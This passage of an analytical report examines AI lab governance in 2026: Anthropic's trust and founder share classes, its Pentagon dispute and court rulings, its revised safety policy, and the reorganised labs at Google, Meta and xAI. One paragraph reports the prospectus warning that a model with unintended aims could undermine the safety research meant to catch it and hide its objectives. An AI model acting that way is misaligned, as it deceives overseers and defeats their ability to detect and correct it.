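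Five months was a long time for the trustees to leave open the seat their majority depended on. During that time, the board had three directors appointed by the trust (Narasimhan, Reed Hastings of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft) and three it hadn't chosen. The charter let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split along those lines, unless he had a conflict of interest.

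The trust's appointees gained some power from a change to Anthropic's charter. Earlier versions required either 61% of the directors or the director elected by investors to approve certain matters. According to loops, a secret agreement listed those matters. Four of seven directors is only 57%, so the trust's appointees could not have approved them alone. The charter as amended in September no longer contained the rule.

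### Electing an ordinary director

Suppose one of the three seats outside the trust's control comes up for election, and four founders back one candidate while the other three founders and every public shareholder back another. A majority of the founders directs the whole Class F share, so the first candidate wins with 50.1% of the vote, even if every Class A share goes to the second. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that Class A holders generally "will not be able to affect the outcome" of such votes.

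Public shareholders' votes affect the outcome only if the founders can't reach a majority, for instance because three favour each candidate and one abstains. The Class F votes then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a candidate with 60% of the Class A vote would get 60% of the total.

Investors had more say over the board before the listing. Holders of voting preferred shares, the kind that venture investors usually buy, elected one director on their own, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital held that seat. Under the new rules, Class F and Class A holders vote together to elect all three ordinary directors, so investors no longer have a seat outside the founders' control.

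### Curbing or abolishing the trust

A vote against the trust is more complicated because there are several ways to go about it. The mildest concerns a single director. One of the trust's four seats belongs to a "designated" director, and Ifeng describes a special procedure for it:

1. The trustees choose someone for the seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct.
2. The board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision.
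3. If it refuses, the company's employees vote on the matter.

The founders have no Class E shares, which exist for employee votes. They do have a say in the second step, because Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, according to a Reuters report published as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. That one seat in four matters because without it the trust has chosen only three of seven directors. This procedure fits Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. Neither his summary nor Ifeng's states how large a majority the employees would need.

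Abolishing the trust is a bigger step. The charter that loops examined had no provision for shareholders to override the trust. Shareholders could end the Class T share's special power by converting it into ordinary stock, but that would require a supermajority of several classes of stock and the trust's consent, which the trustees could refuse.

Fried and Reiter described a different power, under which a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. The charter contained no such rule, so loops presumed it was in the unpublished trust agreement. It matters a great deal to Fried and Reiter's argument whether the rule survived the listing. The October prospectus allows for the Class T share to be ended, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", but Reuters gives no voting threshold for ending it. Mowshowitz, who worked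 through the filing, names founders and employees as the people who can overrule the trust and doesn't mention investors. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic changed the rule.

Even if Anthropic kept the old rule word for word, the Class F share may have changed who can use it. If the rule counts all general votes, public investors have at most 49.9% and can't reach a supermajority of any size without the founders. The founders can't reach one alone either. If the threshold were two-thirds, for example, they would need another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of the Class A vote, and if it were three-quarters, they would need half. If the rule counts only Class A shares, investors could still act without the Class F share, but the founders could also vote their own Class A holdings of about 240 million shares each.

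### Is a trust that can lose worth having?

Fried thought Anthropic's arrangement was workable because investors could remove the trustees. He told Gioino in June 2026 that trustees who know they can lose their jobs will listen to objections, so they can push the company in a certain direction but "can't go too far". He also credited Anthropic with choosing its structure, whereas OpenAI had arrived at its own through a series of compromises to raise money. But he acknowledged that nobody had tested the arrangement and that getting the trust's agreement could slow a company in a fast-moving business.

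He said this before the press reported the founders' extra votes. If investors now need the founders' support to remove the trust, trustees have less reason to fear investors and more reason to fear the founders. This arrangement would protect the mission from shareholders who want more profit, but would do much less to protect it from founders who change their minds, the danger that worried OpenAI's directors in 2023.

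*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published before the listing, made the sharpest version of the opposite criticism. It argued that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If stockholders could overrule, modify or abolish the trust, it might be useless when safety would cost them a lot of money, which is the situation it was built for.

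The trust's power matters even if others can override it, because the trust's decision stands unless they act. The trustees can replace a director, and anyone who objects then has to organise a coalition, win a vote and explain themselves in public. Investors or founders probably wouldn't go to that trouble over a delayed release or an expensive round of testing. They might do so over an order to shelve the company's best model, and the trust probably couldn't hold out for long against founders and staff who were determined to release it.

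The role of employees is the hardest part to predict. OpenAI's staff, many of whom held shares, helped defeat its board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees have shares too, and the designated-director procedure gives them a formal vote, which would be more orderly than a threat to resign. But some presumably joined because they took the dangers of AI seriously, and they could side with the trustees against a founder.

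For now, the mission depends more on the founders than on the trust. Anthropic defends this in its filing by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which may be true but is hard for an outsider to check. Requiring four of the seven to agree is safer than relying on one chief executive, though they are a close group that left OpenAI together, and two are siblings.

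Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the Class F share lapses. The board will also divide at that point into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers, because a bidder can't replace all the directors at once. The lapse would also give public investors control of the general vote for the first time. If they can also remove the trust, Fried and Reiter's account would fit Anthropic better than it does now.

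Even if the Class T share ended up with somebody who didn't care about the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. But these only require them to weigh the mission alongside other interests, so a board that wanted to favour profit would have plenty of discretion to do so.

### The listing

On 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share for 980 million Class A shares. It was selling about 956 million of them, for $79.4 billion before fees, and existing holders were selling the other 24 million. The banks running the sale could buy up to 147 million more within 30 days. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which counts shares it might later have to issue, such as those owed to staff.

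Some of Anthropic's suppliers bought shares at the same time as its public offering. Zinner (2026) reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. Google invested about $10 billion, but in return the further financing Anthropic could request from Google fell from $20 billion to $10 billion, so Anthropic might have received part of this money anyway. Broadcom bought about $1 billion of stock. It also supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it loans to help pay for it, so it now has three separate interests in the company's survival.

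After closing at just over $97 on the first day, the shares fell almost to $83 on 20 November before closing at $88.91. Measured by the closing price, the amount Anthropic had apparently given up by selling its shares too cheaply fell in a day from more than $13 billion to less than $6 billion. Neither figure is good evidence about the pricing decision, since a higher price might have put off some of the buyers Anthropic needed.

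### Disclosure and pressure

Anthropic's filing for the listing revealed that Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock and options, and that the company had decided against image and video generation to save compute for research and safety. As a listed company, Anthropic must now report its results every quarter. Some people accused it of hiding its third-quarter figures by leaving them out of the October filing. Mowshowitz disagreed, because the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier, and he expected the figures to appear in an amendment.

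He was more critical of how Anthropic wrote about danger. He thought that, to sound like a normal company, it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In the filing, Anthropic does warn investors that its decisions may conflict with their "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests". A company selling shares to the public has reason to include that warning, which protects it from lawsuits, but not to dwell on it.

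Because the trust controls most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and is exempt from the usual requirement to have an independent nominating committee. This allows Daniela Amodei to serve on the committee that reviews the trust's choice of designated director.

Public shareholders can't dismiss the board, but they can sell their shares, and a falling price would make Anthropic's stock less useful for paying staff and raising money. Founders and employees would also see the price every day. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it spent billions. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggested that a good test of Anthropic's independence is whether the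 people with authority to pause a release would still have it after a missed revenue target. That can't be known until Anthropic misses one. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, raised much the same question, citing OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman as the reason for concern.

But shareholders sometimes push a company towards less risk. Reuters gave the example of Meta, which for years resisted activists' attempts to raise children's safety at annual meetings. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. If Anthropic's shareholders ever bring a similar proposal, four founders will be able to vote it down.

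## Anthropic's Pentagon dispute, restricted release and revised safety pledge

Anthropic's founders can outvote public shareholders, but this protects the mission only if they are willing to give up money for it. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, as saying "the real test" will come if public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic faced versions of that test before it listed. In the last week of February 2026, it refused the US defence department's terms for using Claude and dropped a promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. In April, it kept its most capable model off general sale.

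### The refusal

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites a court opinion for what happened next. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

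Anthropic objected that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Better models could resolve the first objection but not the second.

President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove it within 180 days. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. That ban was potentially the most damaging measure, because Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and sells through them, and all three sell cloud services to the Pentagon.

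The department's reasons came largely from a memo by an under secretary, Emil Michael. He cited the refusal and Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a secret operation abroad. He said this raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. News reports in the court record linked the episode to the data company Palantir and the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

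### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they disagreed.

| | Section 3252 of the armed forces code | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
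| Did the government retaliate against Anthropic's views? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect | Sets this designation aside; also blocks Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for it |

The Washington case depended largely on the word "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition concerned the company's actions regardless of its motives. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department couldn't keep using an old one forever.

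Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion, because the same list in the law includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Henderson's reading fits the facts better. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract, and a customer who dislikes such restrictions can usually buy from someone else. The majority partly answered this by pointing out that Claude also ran in contractors' systems, and it allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" without investigating every use. But the evidence that Anthropic would disable a working system was one disputed conversation.

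On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because the court had reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals give the prediction some support, but appeals courts turn down most such requests, and three successes don't show how many similar requests failed. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remains in force. The San Francisco case may also continue, because the government's appeal there was on hold until the Washington court ruled.

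### What the refusal cost

Even if the Pentagon had paid all $200 million of the contract within a year, that would have been only about 1.4% of the $14 billion run-rate Anthropic announced two weeks before it refused. The wider damage is harder to measure. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but Anthropic was suing over that harm and so had a reason to give a high figure.

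Anthropic grew very fast despite any revenue it lost. According to AllMind, its annual run-rate passed $47 billion in May, so even a loss of $3 billion a year would have been about 6% of sales. That month investors valued the company at $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February.

These results make the decision look safer than it was. Reuters called the designation unprecedented, so Amodei could not have known how far the government would go. He also could not have counted on a judge granting a preliminary injunction a month later. If Hegseth's order to contractors had held, Anthropic might have lost much of its compute and many of its customers. Still, the company had just raised $30 billion and could expect to survive losing the contract itself.

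It's unclear whether the refusal also helped the business. It may have attracted customers and staff who agreed with it, but the sales figures don't show whether customers came for that reason or for better models. Anthropic treats the dispute as a risk in its prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and said customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A company that builds products on Claude has some reason to wonder whether Anthropic might one day object to those products too.

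### Keeping Mythos off the market

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it generally, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

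On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards, which passed some requests to a weaker model, were important because many software makers had probably not finished fixing the flaws the new models could exploit. Only about two months had passed since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, much less than the seven-month lead.

Anthropic's prospectus describes how the company makes such decisions. According to Sharma, its Frontier Red Team tests each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and the company may then delay the model, restrict access or withhold it. A board committee on safety and risk helps oversee the process. The description does not commit Anthropic to a specific response to any test result.

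Outsiders can't know how much Anthropic would have earned from a general release of Mythos in April, but they can roughly estimate it. Anthropic's annualized revenue was a little over $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May, or about $3.2 billion a month on average. If a general release would have raised sales by 10% for two months, the restriction cost Anthropic about $640 million. The true figure may be lower because labs were short of compute that spring, so Anthropic would have needed to run Mythos partly on chips that were already serving paying customers.

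On 12 June the government imposed a much harsher restriction, ordering Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a sister model. Anthropic disputed the basis for the order but disabled both models for every customer until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Mythos 5 then returned only for a set of American organisations. At May's pace, the whole company would have sold about $2.3 billion of services in those 18 days. That figure is an upper limit on the immediate loss, because customers could still use Anthropic's other models.

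The Mythos restriction is the easiest of Anthropic's 2026 decisions to defend on commercial grounds alone. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so shareholders could bear much of the loss. The restriction also advertised the model's power and gave important customers an early look at it. The decision is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would sacrifice much profit for safety, though these commercial reasons don't make it wrong.

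### From a promise to pause to permission to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical essay, summarises the central commitment as a promise to "pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe". Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, another critical account, says Anthropic replaced it with regular risk reports, review by outside experts in certain cases, and a roadmap of safety goals that the company calls nonbinding.

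Version 3.4, in force since July, says that Anthropic remains "free to take measures such as pausing the development of our AI systems", a freedom any company has without writing it down.

Under the current policy, Amodei and a Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. But if they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the danger other developers already create, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This check could matter a great deal, because a lab that wants to keep up with a rival would naturally make that argument. Sharma asks who would make sure that managers obtained the approval before going ahead.

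According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic justified the change by arguing that safety commitments are hard to sustain when rivals don't have to keep them, and that stopping alone would only change who led the race. Memorandum finds this argument coherent but objects that everyone in an arms race says the same. It adds that three months later Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, argued that the whole industry should consider the kind of restraint Anthropic had declined to practise alone. Those positions are consistent, however, because a company can reasonably refuse to hold back alone and still want an agreement that also binds its rivals.

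A harder objection is that rivals had made no such binding promise in 2023 either, and Anthropic knew this when it made its own. It may have hoped that other labs or governments would follow, in which case their failure to do so was new information. But the cost of keeping the promise had also risen far higher, since the company was worth about $4 billion in 2023 and $380 billion when it dropped the commitment. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that each weakening of the policy came at a higher valuation. This proves little, because Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily that almost any later decision would have come at a higher one.

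How much the revision saved Anthropic depends on whether the old rule would ever have forced a pause. Suppose it had forced a three-month pause from mid-February, with sales staying at a $14 billion run-rate instead of climbing steadily to the $47 billion they actually reached. Anthropic would have lost about $4 billion in sales over those months and ended them with a run-rate less than a third as high. This probably overstates the loss, since existing models would have kept winning customers. If the chance of such a pause was one in ten, the revision saved an expected $400 million in sales over that period, plus any business Anthropic would later have lost to rivals.

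Sharma suggests that boards should do a similar calculation before approving any launch, by having the finance chief model a 90-day delay. A lab that can't afford such a delay will find it very hard to choose one, whatever its policy.

### What Anthropic tells investors

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risks to the business, by Nolan's count. Anthropic warns there that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also says its models increasingly write its code and do its safety research, so a model with unintended aims could undermine the work meant to catch it. The company says its ability to measure this problem "may decline" as models get better at hiding their objectives.

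Anthropic also tells investors that concern about safety can be bad for business, a risk already apparent from the Pentagon dispute. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes the company's warning that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept evaluators embedded in the company but will adopt other measures to pace AI development only if the whole industry does. He says the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company that believes this has a strong reason not to pause its research, even if its policy allows a pause.

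Anthropic has promised to give 5% or more of its stock to a fund for public benefit, and the founders have made much larger pledges of their own. These pledges give the company no reason to slow down, because the gifts will be worth more if it grows faster.

Outsiders will also find it hard to say when Anthropic has broken its word. Experts told Ortutay that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Outside shareholders can go to court to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held, alone or as a group, at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the case. Sarah Kreps worries that American labs might loosen their models' guardrails as they face more competition from open Chinese models that answer almost anything.

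### Conviction or corporate form?

Goldblatt argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that OpenAI had the most elaborate governance in the industry but "did not visibly resist" the government's demands in the Pentagon dispute, while Anthropic had a thinner structure and did resist. He attributes the difference to "leadership conviction, not corporate form".

The dates support him on Anthropic. The trust's appointees became a majority of the board only on 14 April, nearly seven weeks after the refusal, so the trust can't have forced it. The company's legal duty to weigh the public benefit didn't require a refusal either, since directors could have accepted the terms and called national defence a public benefit.

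Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation probably did little to make refusing the Pentagon easier. Directors of an ordinary company also have wide discretion to turn down one customer, especially one worth 1.4% of sales. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly reject Musk's very high offer in 2022 even if they thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's board could have considered more than the price, but that example is about selling a company rather than refusing a customer.

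The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. The word "visibly" matters because a company can privately negotiate limits that outsiders don't see. The two labs also faced different pressures. Hegseth gave his ultimatum to Anthropic, and once he had carried it out, every other lab knew the consequences of refusing. OpenAI could also hope to win the work that Anthropic lost. A different chief executive might have responded to those incentives the same way.

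OpenAI's structure supports part of Goldblatt's argument. The Foundation's directors may have had the power to object to military terms, depending on the scope of their safety veto, but most of them also help run the business that would negotiate those terms.

Comparing two companies that differ in leaders, structure and finances can't show which difference mattered. Anthropic's conduct is a better test because its leaders and structure stayed the same. It published its revised safety policy, without the pause commitment, on the day Amodei met Hegseth. Within 48 hours, it had given up one costly commitment and kept another.

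Anthropic's stated reasoning doesn't fully explain why it treated the two cases differently. If it is pointless to pause alone because rivals will carry on, it might seem equally pointless to refuse military work that a rival will accept. Anthropic could reasonably answer that it is directly responsible for what Claude does, and less so for the pace of a whole industry. But the costs it could foresee also differed greatly. Refusing the Pentagon's terms was certain to put a small contract at risk, while a long pause would have threatened the whole business.

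Goldblatt is probably right that conviction explains the refusal better than corporate form does, but there is evidently a limit to how much money leaders will give up for their convictions. Stronger evidence for the effect of corporate form would be a case in which a body charged with protecting the mission overruled leaders who wanted to take the money. The closest known case at either lab is the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023, which was reversed after five days.

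## Google, Meta and xAI as labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI each have a parent company that funds them and makes the final decisions, and the parent's founders hold most of its votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google, and Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% at Meta. SpaceX, xAI's parent, expected Elon Musk to hold about 82.4% after its listing, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). None of the three labs has a body like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are outside investors' control and can, at least on paper, overrule the people running the lab.

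Outsiders thought each of these labs was badly behind at some point between 2023 and 2026, and each parent company responded by reorganising its lab. Google's models have recovered, and Meta's have partly recovered. SpaceX's AI business grew very fast, but most of that growth came from sources other than selling its own model.

### Google after Bard

Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, but OpenAI was the first to turn it into a hugely popular product. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. In an advertisement for the launch, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. After journalists noticed, Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8% in a day, cutting the company's value by about $100 billion.

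That fall in the share price is poor evidence about Bard's quality. All chatbots made such errors in 2023, and Microsoft's demonstration of its own chatbot that week contained several. Investors were probably reacting to the idea that Google, whose profits depend on search, had panicked.

Until 2023, Google had two large AI research groups. Google Brain had started inside the company, while DeepMind was a London lab that Google bought in 2014 and that still worked largely on its own. On 20 April 2023 Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet, merged them into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders. According to The Next Web, Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, became chief scientist and reported directly to Pichai. Dean's first big project was a series of models that could handle images and other media as well as text, which became Gemini.

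Google DeepMind (2023) said that merging DeepMind and Google Brain would "accelerate our progress in AI". Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain* suggested that it might mean DeepMind was no longer an independent unit.

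The sceptics had plenty of evidence over the next year. Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023. Two months later it stopped Gemini from making pictures of people because it had drawn Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms. In May 2024 Google began showing AI answers above its search results across the United States, and one of them recommended putting glue on pizza. An observer that summer could reasonably have called the merger a failure.

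By the spring of 2025, outsiders had reason to judge Google more favorably. Gemini 2.5 Pro debuted in March at the top of LMArena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. Google released Gemini 3 that November, and within weeks Sam Altman had declared a "code red" at OpenAI to improve ChatGPT. Google counted 400 million monthly users of the Gemini app in May 2025 and 650 million by the autumn. Its current flagship, Gemini 4, is among the strongest models available to the public.

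### What turned Google around

Neither Google's chips nor its existing products can explain its recovery alone, because it already had both when Bard failed. The other usual explanation is the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind.

Google has used its own AI chips, called TPUs, since 2015. They let it avoid paying Nvidia's high profit margin and competing with other labs for Nvidia's supply. They didn't clearly give Google DeepMind more compute than OpenAI, its main rival, since Epoch AI's central estimates put it slightly behind at the end of 2025. But the advantage may be growing. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, double the previous quarter's figure and more than Google DeepMind's entire estimated use at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind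 won't get all of these chips, because Google also supplies them to customers such as Anthropic.

Google's existing products help it reach users more than they help it build better models. It can offer Gemini to people who already use its search engine, email service or Android phones. Google had most of these advantages in 2023, but Bard still fell far short of ChatGPT. Usage is also a less reliable measure of success for Google, because someone who reads an AI answer at the top of a search page may not have wanted one.

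The merger fits the timing best. Brain and DeepMind had each been training their own large language models, which split Google's researchers and compute between overlapping projects, and the merger moved them onto one. But Google changed other things in those years, including its budget. Alphabet's capital spending, which goes mostly on data centres and the equipment in them, rose from about $31 billion in 2022 to $91 billion in 2025, and nobody can say how two separate labs would have done with that increase.

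The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind probably did the most to improve Google's models, while the company's chips held down the cost of running them and its products brought them users. Search advertising funded all of this, including the two years when Google had little to show for it. The merger was also a sound decision given what Pichai knew in April 2023. He could see that the two groups were duplicating work, and the main risk was that DeepMind's researchers would leave if they lost their independence.

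### Meta starts again

Meta reached its own low point in April 2025 with Llama 4. Its Llama models were open, so anyone could download and run them. Meta reported that one version of Llama 4 had come second on LMArena, but it turned out that Meta had tuned that version for conversation and had not released it. The released version later came 32nd. Some people also accused Meta of training its models on the test questions. A Meta AI executive replied that this was "simply not true", according to Fortune (2026).

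Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. In January 2026, he told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun had left Meta to found a company based on a different approach to AI, so he had some interest in making Meta's language models look bad. But his account is consistent with the denial, because a lab can pick the version of its model that scores best on each test without training on the answers.

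Zuckerberg acted quickly. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) retells the story that Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang told on a podcast. Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI labs. Zuckerberg phoned him for advice that April, and two days later Wang sent a long memo about what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. He recommended hiring a small team of exceptional people and being willing to start from scratch.

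Meta then bought 49% of Scale, and Wang moved to Meta to run its AI work. Wang says in Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026) that the deal took five or six weeks. APH Networks' *Meta Unveils New AI Model Developed by Costly, New Superintelligence Labs* gives the price as $14.3 billion, which valued Scale at about $29 billion. Meta was mainly paying for Wang and a few colleagues. The deal looks poor as a purchase of a data company, because Google and OpenAI soon began taking their business elsewhere.

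Meta also tried to hire the best researchers from other labs, reportedly offering some of them packages worth up to $300 million over four years. In October 2025, months after setting up Meta Superintelligence Labs, it cut about 600 jobs there but spared the new team building its next large model. The cuts match the advice in Wang's memo, as Zuckerberg remembers it, that Meta didn't need many people, though they looked like a sudden reversal to outsiders.

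The biggest decision was how much compute to buy. Zuckerberg recalled that late in 2025 he discussed a cheque for "$100 billion or $200 billion" and asked Wang whether he was sure it would work. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, took Wang aside several times at a gathering of executives to warn that a bad model would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Meta now expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. The low end of that range is close to two-thirds of Meta's 2025 revenue.

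Wang and Zuckerberg told these stories in October 2026, the week they launched a model they were proud of, and people remember their doubts differently after a success. But if Wang quoted Li accurately, Meta's leaders knew how large the risk was. A weak model wouldn't have wasted all the money, because Meta can use many of the same chips to choose which posts and ads to show people.

### From open models to closed ones

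In 2024 Zuckerberg argued publicly for open models. Meta earned its money from advertising, so it lost little by giving Llama away, and it gained from outside developers' improvements. A year later, in a memo about "personal superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

Muse Spark, the new lab's first model, came out on 8 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described it as a closed model and a "pivot" from Meta's earlier strategy. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a "clean break" from Llama, which had received a "middling" reaction. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include new open models.

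Safety may have influenced the change, but the business reason is clearer. Meta now sells developers access to its models and charges subscribers for a coding tool called Muse Code. If it gave the same models away, cloud companies could run them for those customers and charge less. Developers who had built products on Llama could keep the versions they had downloaded, but they could no longer count on Meta's best model being free.

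Muse Spark's reception was better than Llama 4's. Kahn (2026) judged from Meta's own test results that it was competitive with leading models on many tasks, though it didn't beat them on every task. Meta's shares rose 6% that day, but the rise could have had other causes. An updated version, Muse Spark 1.1, followed in July. It still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one coding leaderboard, and Zuckerberg emphasised its "very low cost".

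### Has Meta caught up?

In September Meta launched Muse, an app that carries out personal tasks for the user. In the interview that Huxiu published in Chinese, Wang told the podcast host David Senra that the team built a prototype in a week or two in February, then spent seven months making it reliable, using a list of more than a hundred abilities to test and train. According to figures that Witman cites, people downloaded Muse 2.5 million times in about two weeks. That made it the most popular free app in Apple's store. Billions of people use Meta's other products, but Meta launched Muse only in the United States, and comparing them will be fairer when Muse has been out for longer and in more countries.

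A stronger model followed on 12 October, fourteen months after Meta began a "ground-up overhaul" of its AI work. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announces two versions, Muse Wonder and the larger Muse Wonder Full. Meta claimed the best results of any model on several tests of personal and professional tasks. Bell (2026) reported the company's assessment of itself in the headline *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*.

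Independent test results are less favorable to Meta. In *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 points on its general index of intelligence and Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, 65. The 21-point gap is large, although the comparison is slightly unfair to Meta because Fable 5.2 came out a month later and the score is not for Muse Wonder Full. Meta did better on price. Muse Ember, a small model it released in November, scored 36 at about a fiftieth of the cost per task.

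Meta is therefore competing again but isn't leading, except perhaps in cheap models. That is a respectable result for a lab that started again in the summer of 2025, but it's hard to call it a good return on the money yet. Whether it becomes one depends mostly on what happens after 2026, such as how many people pay for Muse and whether better models help Meta sell advertising.

### xAI's two mergers and eleven departures

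Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 co-founders, several of whom had worked at DeepMind, Google or OpenAI. Its chatbot is Grok. In March 2025 xAI bought X (formerly Twitter), which Musk also owned. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI for $250 billion in shares. In May, Musk dissolved xAI as a separate company and renamed it SpaceXAI, according to DoNews' *xAI*, a Chinese page of dated headlines.

Musk controlled the buyer and the seller both times, so neither price came from bargaining between independent parties. In January 2026 Tesla, the listed carmaker that Musk runs, invested $2 billion in xAI at a valuation of about $230 billion. Tesla shareholders are suing him over the investment, arguing that he directed their capital into his own private venture.

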